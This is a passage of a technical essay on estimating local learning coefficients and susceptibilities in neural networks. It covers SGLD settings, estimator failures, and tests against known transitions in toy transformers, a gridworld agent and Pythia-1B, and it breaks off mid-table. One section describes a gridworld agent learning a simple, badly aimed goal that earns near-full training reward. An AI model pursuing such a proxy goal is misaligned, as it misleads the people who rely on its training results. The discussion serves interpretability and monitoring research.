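The first term moves the parameters towards lower loss, using the gradient on a small batch of $m$ examples. The second pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The third adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ to every parameter, which lets the sampler move along directions where the loss is flat. The step size $\eta$ sets both the step length and the amount of noise.

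Using small batches saves much computation but removes the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compares SGLD with a standard sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. But the test network had only about 800 weights, so this is weak evidence that they would agree on networks with billions of weights.

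### Burn-in, chains and tuning

The sampler starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss climbs until it reaches its typical level under the localized posterior. Including draws from this climb would make the estimate too low, so experimenters discard these early draws, called the burn-in, and use only those made after the loss has levelled off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.

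Most experimenters run several chains, separate sampling runs from the same checkpoint with different noise. Large disagreement between chains shows that something has gone wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the sampling worked, because all the chains start in the same place and can all stop too early.

Model size and the number of sampling chains vary between studies. Lau and colleagues sampled linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains on small transformers trained on regression problems. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used four chains.

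| Network | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Step size $\eta$ | Steps per chain | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, about 100M parameters | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Regression transformers | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Transformers in the attention-head study | 30 | 200 | 0.001 | 200 | 0 |

The value in the first row comes from the theory, which sets $\beta = 1/\log n$. With a million data points, that makes $n\beta$ about 72,000. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better. But for a given $\lambda$, the average excess loss of the draws is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so it is about 2,400 times as large at $n\beta = 30$ as at 72,000. The volume law holds in the limit of very small excess loss, so an estimate at $n\beta = 30$ describes the landscape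 on a much coarser scale.

The localization strength $\gamma$ can also matter less than it seems to. In a direction where the loss is flat, $\gamma = 0.01$ would eventually let a parameter spread to a standard deviation of 10, but 4,000 steps of size 0.00005 move it only about 0.45 from its starting point. In the regression transformers, the sampler therefore stayed local more because the chain was short than because of $\gamma$, so doubling the number of steps could change the estimate.

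Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not reach its typical loss in time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, or the chain diverges altogether. Larger networks tend to need smaller steps and hence more of them. To check the step size, they recommend computing how often a more exact sampler would accept the proposed steps, and aiming for 90–95%. Their advice for rates outside that range appears to be reversed, because a low acceptance rate is a sign of numerical error, which calls for smaller steps.

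If the estimator's settings were tuned separately for each checkpoint, it would be hard to tell whether a change in the estimate came from the network or from the settings. When Lau and colleagues followed an image classifier through training, they tuned once and kept the settings fixed. This makes the estimates comparable, but the settings suit some checkpoints better than others. A few chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and the team removed them by hand.

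The best test of the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinearity in between. They are among the few deep networks whose true learning coefficient mathematicians have derived. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely tracked the theoretical values in networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, including networks first trained by gradient descent. No one has derived such values for language models, so the estimator can't be checked directly on them.

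### Negative estimates

The estimated LLC can be negative, although the true LLC cannot. The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from the average loss over sampled weights. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, the sampler can reach weights with lower loss, and the difference may fall below zero.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* works this out for one parameter with loss $\frac12(u-b)^2$ and a checkpoint at $u = 0$, a distance $b$ from the minimum. Writing $a$ for $n\beta$, the estimate is

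$$\frac{a}{2(a+\gamma)} - \frac{a^2b^2(a+2\gamma)}{2(a+\gamma)^2}.$$

The true LLC at the minimum is 1/2. With $a = 30$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is 0.48 for a checkpoint exactly at the minimum, 0.33 at a distance of 0.1, and $-0.86$ at a distance of 0.3.

The value of 0.33 is more troublesome because it looks like an ordinary LLC, while a negative estimate is obviously wrong. Checkpoints saved midway through training are usually not at a minimum, so the estimate can rise from one to the next simply because the network has moved closer to a minimum, without any change in the shape of the loss around it.

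A stronger spring or a shorter chain keeps the sampler from drifting to lower loss, but both also limit how much of the landscape it explores, and a very strong spring can outweigh the loss entirely. Another remedy is to replace the loss. In the same study of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, the experimenters instead measured how far the altered model's predictions diverged from the checkpoint's. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum by construction. The estimate then describes how tightly the model's current predictions constrain its parameters, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

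### The quadratic approximation

When the loss near a checkpoint is exactly quadratic, the estimate has a simple formula. Let $\mu_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$, so that moving a distance $u$ adds $\frac12\mu_i u^2$ to the loss. Write $\tau$ for $n\beta$ and $r^2$ for $1/\gamma$, so that $r$ is the distance the spring allows. The localized posterior is then Gaussian, with variance $1/(\tau\mu_i + 1/r^2)$ in direction $i$. Multiplying the average excess loss by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives

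$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1 + \tau r^2\mu_i}.$$

If three directions have curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, and $\tau r^2 = 100$, the first direction contributes $100/101$, the second $1/2$ and the third nothing. Half the sum is about 0.745.

The true LLC is 1, because two directions constrain the loss and each contributes one half. The estimator counts almost all of the steep direction's contribution but only half of the shallow one's. For the same checkpoint, the estimate is 0.995 with $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$ and 0.255 with $\tau r^2 = 1$. An LLC estimate is therefore of little use unless its settings are also reported.

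Changing the units of a parameter has a similar effect. Rescaling the shallow direction by a factor of 10 raises its curvature from 0.01 to 1 and the estimate from 0.745 to 0.990, although the network still computes the same function. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC itself stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, but their proof concerns the limit of small tolerance and does not cover estimates made at finite settings.

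Hoogland and van Wingerden suggest in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* that the exact values of LLC estimates matter less than their order, so a model with a higher LLC should have a higher estimate. The quadratic formula shows that estimates can get even the order wrong. At $\tau r^2 = 100$, a checkpoint with one direction of curvature 1 has an estimate of 0.495, while a checkpoint with two directions of curvature 0.001 has an estimate of 0.091, although its true LLC is twice as large.

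Pythia-1B has no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the estimate depends on the experimenter's settings. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that the count of constrained directions kept growing roughly as $(\tau r^2)^{0.6}$ as $\tau r^2$ went from 10,000 to a million. If a network did have a clear gap, the experimenter could choose settings inside it, and the estimate would hardly depend on the exact choice.

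The formula can also be used to measure what the LLC adds to curvature, since any difference between the full estimate and the quadratic one must come from higher-order terms such as $u^4$. In Pythia-1B this difference was tiny as long as the sampler stayed where the model's predictions hardly changed. At $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$, the fourth-order correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate. This seriously challenges the argument that curvature is the wrong measure, at least at the scale on which an experimenter can sample. The result comes from one model and one bracket-matching task, and it does not contradict the theory, which concerns the limit of small tolerance.

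### Refined coefficients

Researchers can also restrict the LLC to one part of a network or to one kind of data. A weight-refined LLC varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and freezes the rest, so the sampler, the spring and the volume law apply only to that component's weights. A data-refined LLC uses all the weights but computes the loss on a chosen kind of data. Researchers can also combine the two.

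Weight-refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole model. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, freezing either parameter leaves a quadratic loss in the other, so each parameter has an LLC of 1/2 on its own. The pair also has an LLC of 1/2, because the loss depends only on the sum $u+v$.

The opposite can happen when two components are redundant. Suppose the output is $a + b - ab$ and the checkpoint is at $a = b = 1$. Changing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output at 1, so both refined LLCs are zero. Changing both alters the output, and the joint LLC is 1/2. A researcher who measured the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

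A data-refined LLC can use another model's predictions in place of a collection of texts. One version in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* uses the predictions of a simpler, one-layer transformer as the target, and the loss is the divergence between those predictions and the larger model's. A low value for a component would then suggest that its weights matter little for the behaviour that the simpler model can also produce. With any data other than the training data, there is no reason to expect the checkpoint to be at a minimum of the new loss, so the estimate may be too low or negative for the reason given above.

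### Model sizes and compute

*From Global to Local* (July 2025) reported that the largest language models studied this way had 100 million parameters. Three months later, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. They used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

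The true LLC of these models is unknown, so the team checked the estimates indirectly. A network with a low LLC should tolerate rougher rounding of its weights, because more of the nearby weight settings are almost as good. The team rounded each checkpoint's weights to a limited number of distinct values and recorded the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this count rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC ($R^2 = 0.98$).

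The check is encouraging but less strict than it appears in the figure. The fit leaves out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so a close correlation is easier to obtain than it would be between unrelated models. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the main text describes a straight line for the number of values itself. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are sensitivity to the sampler's settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values.

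The largest model whose LLC has been estimated so far is Pythia-6.9B. A larger model has been sampled, a reward model (a network that scores answers, used to train other models) built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and it is the largest sampled so far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples the reward model's parameters from the same localized posterior, but uses them to estimate susceptibilities, which measure how the posterior responds to a shift in the data.

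Estimating the LLC takes little compute for small networks. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, it took about one hour per training run on a single TPU, a Google chip for machine learning. One SGLD step takes about as much compute as one training step with the same batch size, so the total grows predictably with the number of steps. The attention-head study ran four chains of 200 steps, or 800 steps per checkpoint, and the regression study ran eight chains of 4,000 steps, or 32,000 per checkpoint.

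Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint can take far more compute than a short fine-tune. A run of 400 steps with a checkpoint every 10 has 40 checkpoints. At 800 sampling steps per checkpoint, the LLC curve takes 32,000 steps in total, or 80 times as many as the fine-tune. At 32,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, it takes 3,200 times as many.

The lower figure is still practical in absolute terms. Updating a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model of 7 billion parameters and batches of 32 texts of 512 tokens, 800 steps require about $5.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which take about 23 minutes on a processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Forty checkpoints would take about 15 hours. The longer chains would take about 15 hours per checkpoint. The trial runs needed to choose the settings would add to these times.

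## How well learning-coefficient curves mark known changes in a network

An LLC curve plots the LLC estimate at each checkpoint against training steps. To test whether the curve can show when a network changed, researchers need a network where another method, such as a behavioural test or an intervention on the network's parts, already shows when the change happened. They have run such tests on networks ranging from toy models to Pythia-1B, but the tests differ a good deal in how independently the experimenters established the change.

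### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed two networks through training. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to do linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt listed inputs with outputs generated by a hidden linear rule, which the network had to work out to predict the next output.

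Plateaus in the local learning coefficient curve marked the boundaries between stages in each training run. The estimates were smoothed, and a boundary was placed wherever their slope against the logarithm of the training step was at or near zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithm and the definition of "near". Once the researcher has fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgement.

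| Network and stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions, predicts common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form |
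| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the prompt |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns the rule from the prompt |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still, and many weights go to zero |
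| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing significant |

The induction heads are the best evidence here, because researchers had already described them in transformers of this design. An induction head lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. If the name "Dursley" has already appeared, the model can predict the rest of the name when its first piece reappears. The head depends on previous-token heads in the layer below, which attend to the token just before the current one. Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of attention directly and found that attention to the previous token rose from step 6,500 to step 17,000, and that the induction heads' attention pattern appeared after step 8,500. Over the same period, the model became better at predicting late tokens in a text relative to early ones.

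When the team retrained the networks across five random seeds, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. In three of the seeds, the last language stage split in two.

The match is weaker evidence that the curves show when changes happen. The team drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes that fit them. They had many measures to choose from, and some stages were very long. A 5,600-step interval early in training is likely to contain some interesting change wherever it starts and ends. The changes also cross the boundaries. The heads that later form the induction circuit began to read each other's output before step 6,500, when neither the model's answers nor its attention patterns had measurably changed.

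The boundaries on the LLC curve are the pauses between changes, so even a perfect match would date each change only roughly. For example, the curve places the formation of induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000, a window of about a sixth of the run.

The falls in the LLC are more interesting than the rises, because one large fall accompanied a harmful change that barely showed in the training loss. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression network's LLC fell by 56, about a third of what it had gained, while the loss improved by only 0.12 out of a total of 2.68. Over the same period, the network became worse at handling inputs larger than those typical in training. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

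The LLC fell during this change, though, and the language model's LLC also fell slightly while its previous-token heads were forming, so anyone looking only for rises would have missed both changes. The free-energy formula allows such falls, since a lower LLC at the same loss means a lower free energy. But the standard account of a transition describes a rise, and Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of the falls as an open problem.

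Hoogland and colleagues also computed two standard summaries of curvature for the regression network: the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the largest few individual curvatures. These revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. The LLC estimate is therefore better than those two summaries, but not necessarily better than curvature as a whole. Suppose a network has one direction of curvature 100 and later has ten directions of curvature 1 instead. The sum falls from 100 to 10, while the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, with $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$, rises from 0.5 to 5, even though the loss is exactly quadratic at both times.

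A curve for the whole network cannot show which part changed, so the attention-head study described earlier computed a weight-refined LLC for each head. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, the refined version separates the roles of heads in models whose mechanisms are known. This is useful for sorting heads by what they do, which is easier than finding when each head acquired its role.

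### A gridworld agent whose behaviour can be computed exactly

Elliott and colleagues ran a stricter test, because they derived their prediction from the theory beforehand. They predicted that an agent's regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it earns, would fall in sudden steps during training and the LLC would rise at each step.

Their agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns less the longer it takes. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so they could compute the regret exactly at every checkpoint. The behavioural onset therefore has no sampling error, unlike any onset measured in a language model.

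The agent's behaviour passed through distinct phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed firmly for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. A program assigned checkpoints to phases by how close the agent's action probabilities were to each pattern, so the labels did not depend on the LLC.

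As predicted, the LLC rose quickly at the transitions and was higher in later phases. The estimate for the first phase was fairly consistent across 25 seeds, at 28.4 ± 5.7. This is the clearest case of an LLC curve marking a phase transition in behaviour that the experimenters had identified by other means.

In the final phase, however, the LLC fell gradually in every run while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the parameters represent the policy. A gradual fall in the LLC therefore does not necessarily indicate a change in the agent's behaviour.

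They also conclude that training need not produce the agent that earns the most reward, because it trades reward against simplicity. For example, if the cheese is nearly always in the corner, a policy that always runs there earns almost full reward in training, although it is pursuing the wrong thing. The free-energy formula implies that the posterior favours this policy until $n/\log n$, where $n$ is here the number of episodes, exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret.

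Suppose the cheese-seeking policy has an LLC 20 higher and a regret 0.05 lower than a simpler, badly aimed policy. The posterior then switches to the cheese-seeking policy at about 3,200 episodes. If the cheese is elsewhere a tenth as often, the difference in regret falls to 0.005 and the switch comes at about 43,000 episodes. So a simple, badly aimed policy can persist for a long time when exceptions are rare in the training data. This argument is about the posterior, not gradient training.

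In this game, the LLC rose as the agent's goal improved and the mouse learned to look for the cheese. A developer who treated every rise as a warning would have stopped the run during this improvement.

### A toy network with few clean jumps

One researcher's informal test, published on a forum in 2026, had less encouraging results. The test used the kind of toy network in which Chen and colleagues had studied transitions, with a single hidden layer that compresses many sparse features into two dimensions. It focused on a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which is roughly the number of dimensions the matrix uses.

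Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed a plateau followed by a clean jump in rank. The LLC at the jump was higher than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the network's features had emerged much earlier, around step 700. A researcher who used the LLC curve to date their emergence would have dated it too late, even though the curve tracked the jump in rank as intended.

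The researcher then made the data much less sparse, so the network kept exactly two features and had no transition to go through. The LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. If this result holds up, drift alone is not a sign that structure is forming.

The two settings use different data, which weakens the comparison. Denser data change the size of the loss and its curvature, and an LLC estimate at finite settings depends on both, so part of the threefold difference could be a change of scale. This problem does not affect the low share of clean jumps, which is a good reason to repeat any LLC measurement over several seeds.

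### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The networks so far are tiny. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* tests the idea on Pythia-1B, using all 154 released checkpoints. The task is to close nested brackets. For example, after `( [ ]`, the model should predict `)`. Pythia-1B learns this gradually, and by the end of training its top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point too.

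The experimenters first identified the components that perform the task, without using any geometry. The model has 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately), or 144 components in total. They switched components off and restored them one by one, and found 26 that form a circuit. Some encode the token, others track which brackets are open, and later ones retrieve the required type and produce the answer.

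They then checked this account on new strings by removing the part of the signal that tracks open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of equal size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Few studies of learning coefficients in language models have been able to compare the coefficients with such a well-tested mechanism.

A component's causal effect at a checkpoint is the change in the model's predictions when its output is set to zero. The experimenters compared this with three measures of geometry:

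- The Fisher trace is half the sum of the curvatures over all of a component's weight directions. It gives the average damage from a small random change to those weights.
- The count-like estimate is the quadratic LLC formula at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$. At such a high value each well-constrained direction adds about one half, however steep it is.
- The gain curvature is the curvature along a single direction, in which the component's whole output grows or shrinks.

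The LLC formula gives an estimate proportional to the Fisher trace when $\tau r^2$ is small and a count-like estimate when $\tau r^2$ is large.

To test timing, the experimenters ranked the changes in each quantity between consecutive checkpoints. They removed whatever the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict, then correlated what was left. The table gives the median of these partial rank correlations. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the typical causal effect across the whole model instead of the component's own.

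| Geometric measure | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Paired with the model-wide trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count-like estimate | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The study's headline result is a correlation of 0.51 between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect. The correlation is positive for 97% of the components, and results were similar on fresh bracket strings. But a component's Fisher trace correlates almost as well with the model-wide trend (0.50), and still correlates at 0.26 with the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component. The trace therefore shows mainly when causal effects were changing across the model, and is much less informative about which component was changing.

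The count-like estimate follows individual components but not the circuit, where the correlation is 0.09. A simple example shows why. Let a component's output be $s\theta$, where $\theta$ is its one parameter, currently equal to 1, and $s$ is a scale set by the rest of the network. With a squared-error loss, the curvature, which here equals the trace, is $s^2$, and setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by $s^2/2$. If $s$ grows from 1 to 10, this damage and the trace both grow a hundredfold. The LLC stays at 1/2 because the loss still constrains one direction.

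The effect of circuit components in Pythia-1B seems to have increased along directions that the loss already constrained, which adds to the trace but not to the count. This is a serious limitation because the count corresponds to the LLC proper, so a mechanism can become much more important to a model's behaviour without its LLC changing.

The gain curvature predicts causal effect best by far. This is expected, because setting an output to zero is an extreme way of shrinking it. Once the experimenters controlled for gain curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining link with causal effect (0.07 for changes). So when the researcher has already chosen a component and a behaviour, one number per component can replace a measurement over millions of weights.

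The eight heads in the model's first attention layer are redundant, so removing all of them does far more damage than the separate removals added together. This is a further problem, because changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight (0.03).

A component's curve can also rise when the component itself has not changed. The experimenters built hybrid models that mixed weights from neighbouring checkpoints to split each change in the Fisher trace by its source. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, later layers for 44% and earlier layers for 35%. Late in training, the traces of most components rose because their inputs had changed, while the changes in their own weights would typically have lowered the traces. A refined curve therefore measures how much the model currently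 depends on a component's exact weights, which can change while those weights stay the same.

Pythia-1B learned brackets slowly, and most of its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the study tests whether geometry and function change together over a long run, not whether geometry can pinpoint a sudden onset. It covers only one model, one training run and one artificial task.

### When the sampler leaves the trained model behind

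The experimenters calculated the figures in the table from curvatures they computed directly. They avoided the usual SGLD sampler because of how it affected the model.

If neither the loss nor the spring term that pulls weights toward the checkpoint holds a weight back, $s$ steps of SGLD move it about $\sqrt{\eta s}$ from the checkpoint. With $\eta = 0.000025$ and 160 steps, this distance is 0.063, which is larger than the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B. In test runs, the sampler typically ended almost five times the typical weight size away from the checkpoint.

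The sampled networks no longer worked. Their average loss on closing brackets was 10.56, compared with 1.38 for the model at the final checkpoint and 10.83 for guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. When the experimenters removed the loss gradient from the sampler, leaving only noise and the weak spring, the average was 11.59. The loss gradient therefore had a small effect, but the sampler was mostly measuring how random damage affects a language model.

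An estimate made this way can still produce a convincing curve. If every draw ruins the network and leaves it with about the same loss, the estimate varies only with the checkpoint's own loss, rising by $n\beta$ times any fall in it. This is roughly what happened in Pythia-1B, where the SGLD estimate for the whole model had a correlation of −0.99 with the loss across the 154 checkpoints.

The published figures for the small transformers allow the same check. For the regression network, $n\beta$ was 66.7. Over the first 1,000 steps the loss fell by 0.32, which multiplied by $n\beta$ gives 21.3, and the LLC estimate rose by 21.4. Over the next 39,000 steps the loss fell by 2.21, which gives 147, and the estimate rose by 149. So the average loss of the sampled networks hardly changed while the trained network did nearly all of its learning, and anyone with the loss curve could have predicted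 these rises.

In the language model, the learning-coefficient estimate rose by 8.6 while induction heads formed. With $n\beta = 21.7$, the fall in loss over that period accounts for a rise of 8.7. But in the first 900 steps, the estimate rose only about half as much as the fall in loss would imply, so the sampled networks were improving too.

The falls in the LLC pass this check, because the loss was also falling, which by itself would have raised the estimate. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression network's own loss fell by 0.12, while the average loss of the sampled networks fell by almost 1. The network had become much more tolerant of random changes to its weights, which the loss curve does not show.

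The gridworld result needs the same scrutiny, because if the sampler made every policy equally bad, the estimated LLC would also rise whenever regret fell. This cannot explain the downward drift in the final phase, because regret was hardly changing then.

Better settings did not solve the problem in Pythia-1B. With a much stronger spring ($\gamma = 100$) and a much higher inverse temperature, the sampler still moved about three times the typical weight size. The loss gradient had more influence, so the sampler found networks with a lower loss than the checkpoint on the small batch of brackets. At the smaller of two step sizes, the estimates were negative in at least 21 of 24 test cases.

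The spring had to be strengthened by a further factor of about 7,000 to keep the sampler close enough to preserve the predictions. At that strength, the loss no longer influences where the sampler goes, so the draws are just small random displacements, and their average excess loss gives the Fisher trace.

The experimenters instead defined the acceptable region explicitly and discarded draws outside it. Inside the region, a draw's predictions differ from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats on average (the nat is the unit of the loss), and its accuracy differs by at most two percentage points. A researcher who uses the ordinary sampler can at least report the average sampled loss alongside the checkpoint's, to show whether the draws still resemble the trained model.

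Unlike the local measures, the estimate from the wide-ranging SGLD sampler followed fairly well how accurately a linear readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's activations. Across checkpoints, the median partial correlation between the estimate's level and the readout's accuracy was 0.46. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was 0.02. The two rose over the same long period but not at the same moments, so the estimate cannot be used to date changes in the readout's accuracy.

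### From artificial brackets to natural text

The experimenters also estimated an LLC for each of the 144 components at the final checkpoint, using a more exact sampler that stayed close to that checkpoint. On artificial bracket strings, the ranking of components by LLC agreed fairly well with their ranking by causal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18.

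Some of the fall may be due to the data. The natural texts contained only 177 closing brackets to score, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the experimenters had not identified a circuit for natural text. Reducing each component's output by just 1%, instead of switching it off, still gave only 0.19 on natural text, so the crudeness of switching components off does not fully explain the fall.

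The choice of units matters at least as much. In the main comparison, the experimenters moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither choice is obviously right, and the second also changed the size of the displacements. A researcher who tried both and reported the better one could make the method look far more reliable than it is, so the units are among the settings to fix before anyone looks at the behaviour.

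The result on natural text matters for any attempt to track a broad disposition. Unlike brackets, harmful advice has no known algorithm and no correct answer at each position, and its data look much more like natural text than like strings of brackets.

### Reading a bump or a flat stretch

A bump in an LLC curve is a reason to examine the neighbouring checkpoints with other tools, though the two losses that make up the estimate are worth plotting first. If only the checkpoint's own loss moved, the bump just reflects the change in the loss curve. If the sampled loss moved, the network has become more or less sensitive to changes in its weights, and the cause may be a new mechanism, a reorganisation that doesn't change behaviour, or a checkpoint that lies closer to a minimum than the last one.

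How far to trust a bend also depends on how often curves bend when there is no transition, which none of these tests measured. Suppose a curve bends at 80% of transitions and in 20% of equally long stretches of training that contain none. If one stretch in ten contains a transition, 100 stretches would produce 8 correct bends and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of the bends would mark a transition. Repeating the run with other seeds would help, because a bend that appears at the same point across seeds is unlikely to be sampling noise.

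A flat stretch is even weaker evidence, and it cannot show that a model's behaviour stayed the same. Hoogland and colleagues treat plateaus as pauses between stages and expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the curve. The LLC can also stay flat when the loss starts to constrain one direction and stops constraining another, because the resulting changes of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel. And if a mechanism grows stronger along directions that the loss already constrains, as the bracket circuit appears to have done, the LLC need not change.

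## Susceptibilities: measuring how a network responds to a shift in its data

A susceptibility measures how an LLC estimate, which describes a checkpoint on one fixed set of data, would change if the data changed slightly. Researchers can use it to measure how strongly a kind of text, such as harmful advice, is linked to a part of the network, such as one attention head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

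### From a derivative to a covariance

Let $L$ be the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on some other text. If the other text makes up a small share $h$ of the mixture, the loss becomes

$$L_h = (1-h)L + hL' = L + h\,\Delta L, \qquad \Delta L = L' - L.$$

This changes the localized posterior. Choose some quantity $\phi(w)$ that depends on the parameters, called an observable, and let $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ be its average over the changed posterior. The susceptibility is

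$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Measuring this directly would mean sampling two nearly identical posteriors and subtracting one noisy average from the other. A short calculation avoids the second posterior. The changed posterior is the original one multiplied by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$ and rescaled, so

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle},$$

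where the brackets on the right are averages over the original posterior. At $h=0$ the numerator changes at the rate $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator at the rate $-n\beta\langle\Delta L\rangle$. The quotient rule, followed by division by $n\beta$, gives

$$\chi = -\left(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\right) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

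This formula involves only the original posterior, so the same draws can be reused for any number of perturbations. At each draw, the experimenter records $\phi$ and the loss on every text of interest. Adding texts requires more loss evaluations but no more sampling.

We can check the formula in a one-parameter case. Let $L = \frac12 w^2$ and $L' = \frac12(w-1)^2$. The mixed loss has its minimum at $w = h$, so the average of $w$ should change at a rate of 1 with respect to $h$. Without the localizing spring, the variance of $w$ is $1/(n\beta)$. Since $\Delta L = \frac12 - w$, the covariance of $w$ and $\Delta L$ is $-1/(n\beta)$. This gives $\chi = 1/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the expected rate of 1.

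To study individual components, Baker and colleagues use the excess loss $L(w) - L(w^*)$ as their observable and vary only one component's weights at a time. The weight-refined LLC is computed from the average of this quantity, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a component's refined LLC changes as the data shift. Each component needs its own draws, which Baker and colleagues call the main obstacle to scaling the method.

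This choice of observable can miss the direction in which new data push the weights, as the same one-parameter case shows. If the observable is the excess loss $\frac12 w^2$ instead of $w$, its covariance with $\Delta L$ is exactly zero. The new data pull $w$ towards 1, but a small step away from the minimum doesn't change the original loss to first order. When the loss is quadratic and the checkpoint is at the minimum, the excess-loss susceptibility therefore responds to the curvature of the loss on the new text but not to the direction of the push. Real checkpoints rarely meet these conditions exactly, but that direction is a large part of what matters in a fine-tune.

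### Expression and suppression

The perturbation can be as small as a single token in its context. Suppose a text has mentioned "the cat" and later repeats "the", and the token of interest is the "cat" that comes next. An experimenter draws three settings of head A's weights and three of head B's. For simplicity, both sets raise the overall loss by the same amounts.

| Draw | Rise in overall loss | Loss on "cat", varying A | Loss on "cat", varying B |
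|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
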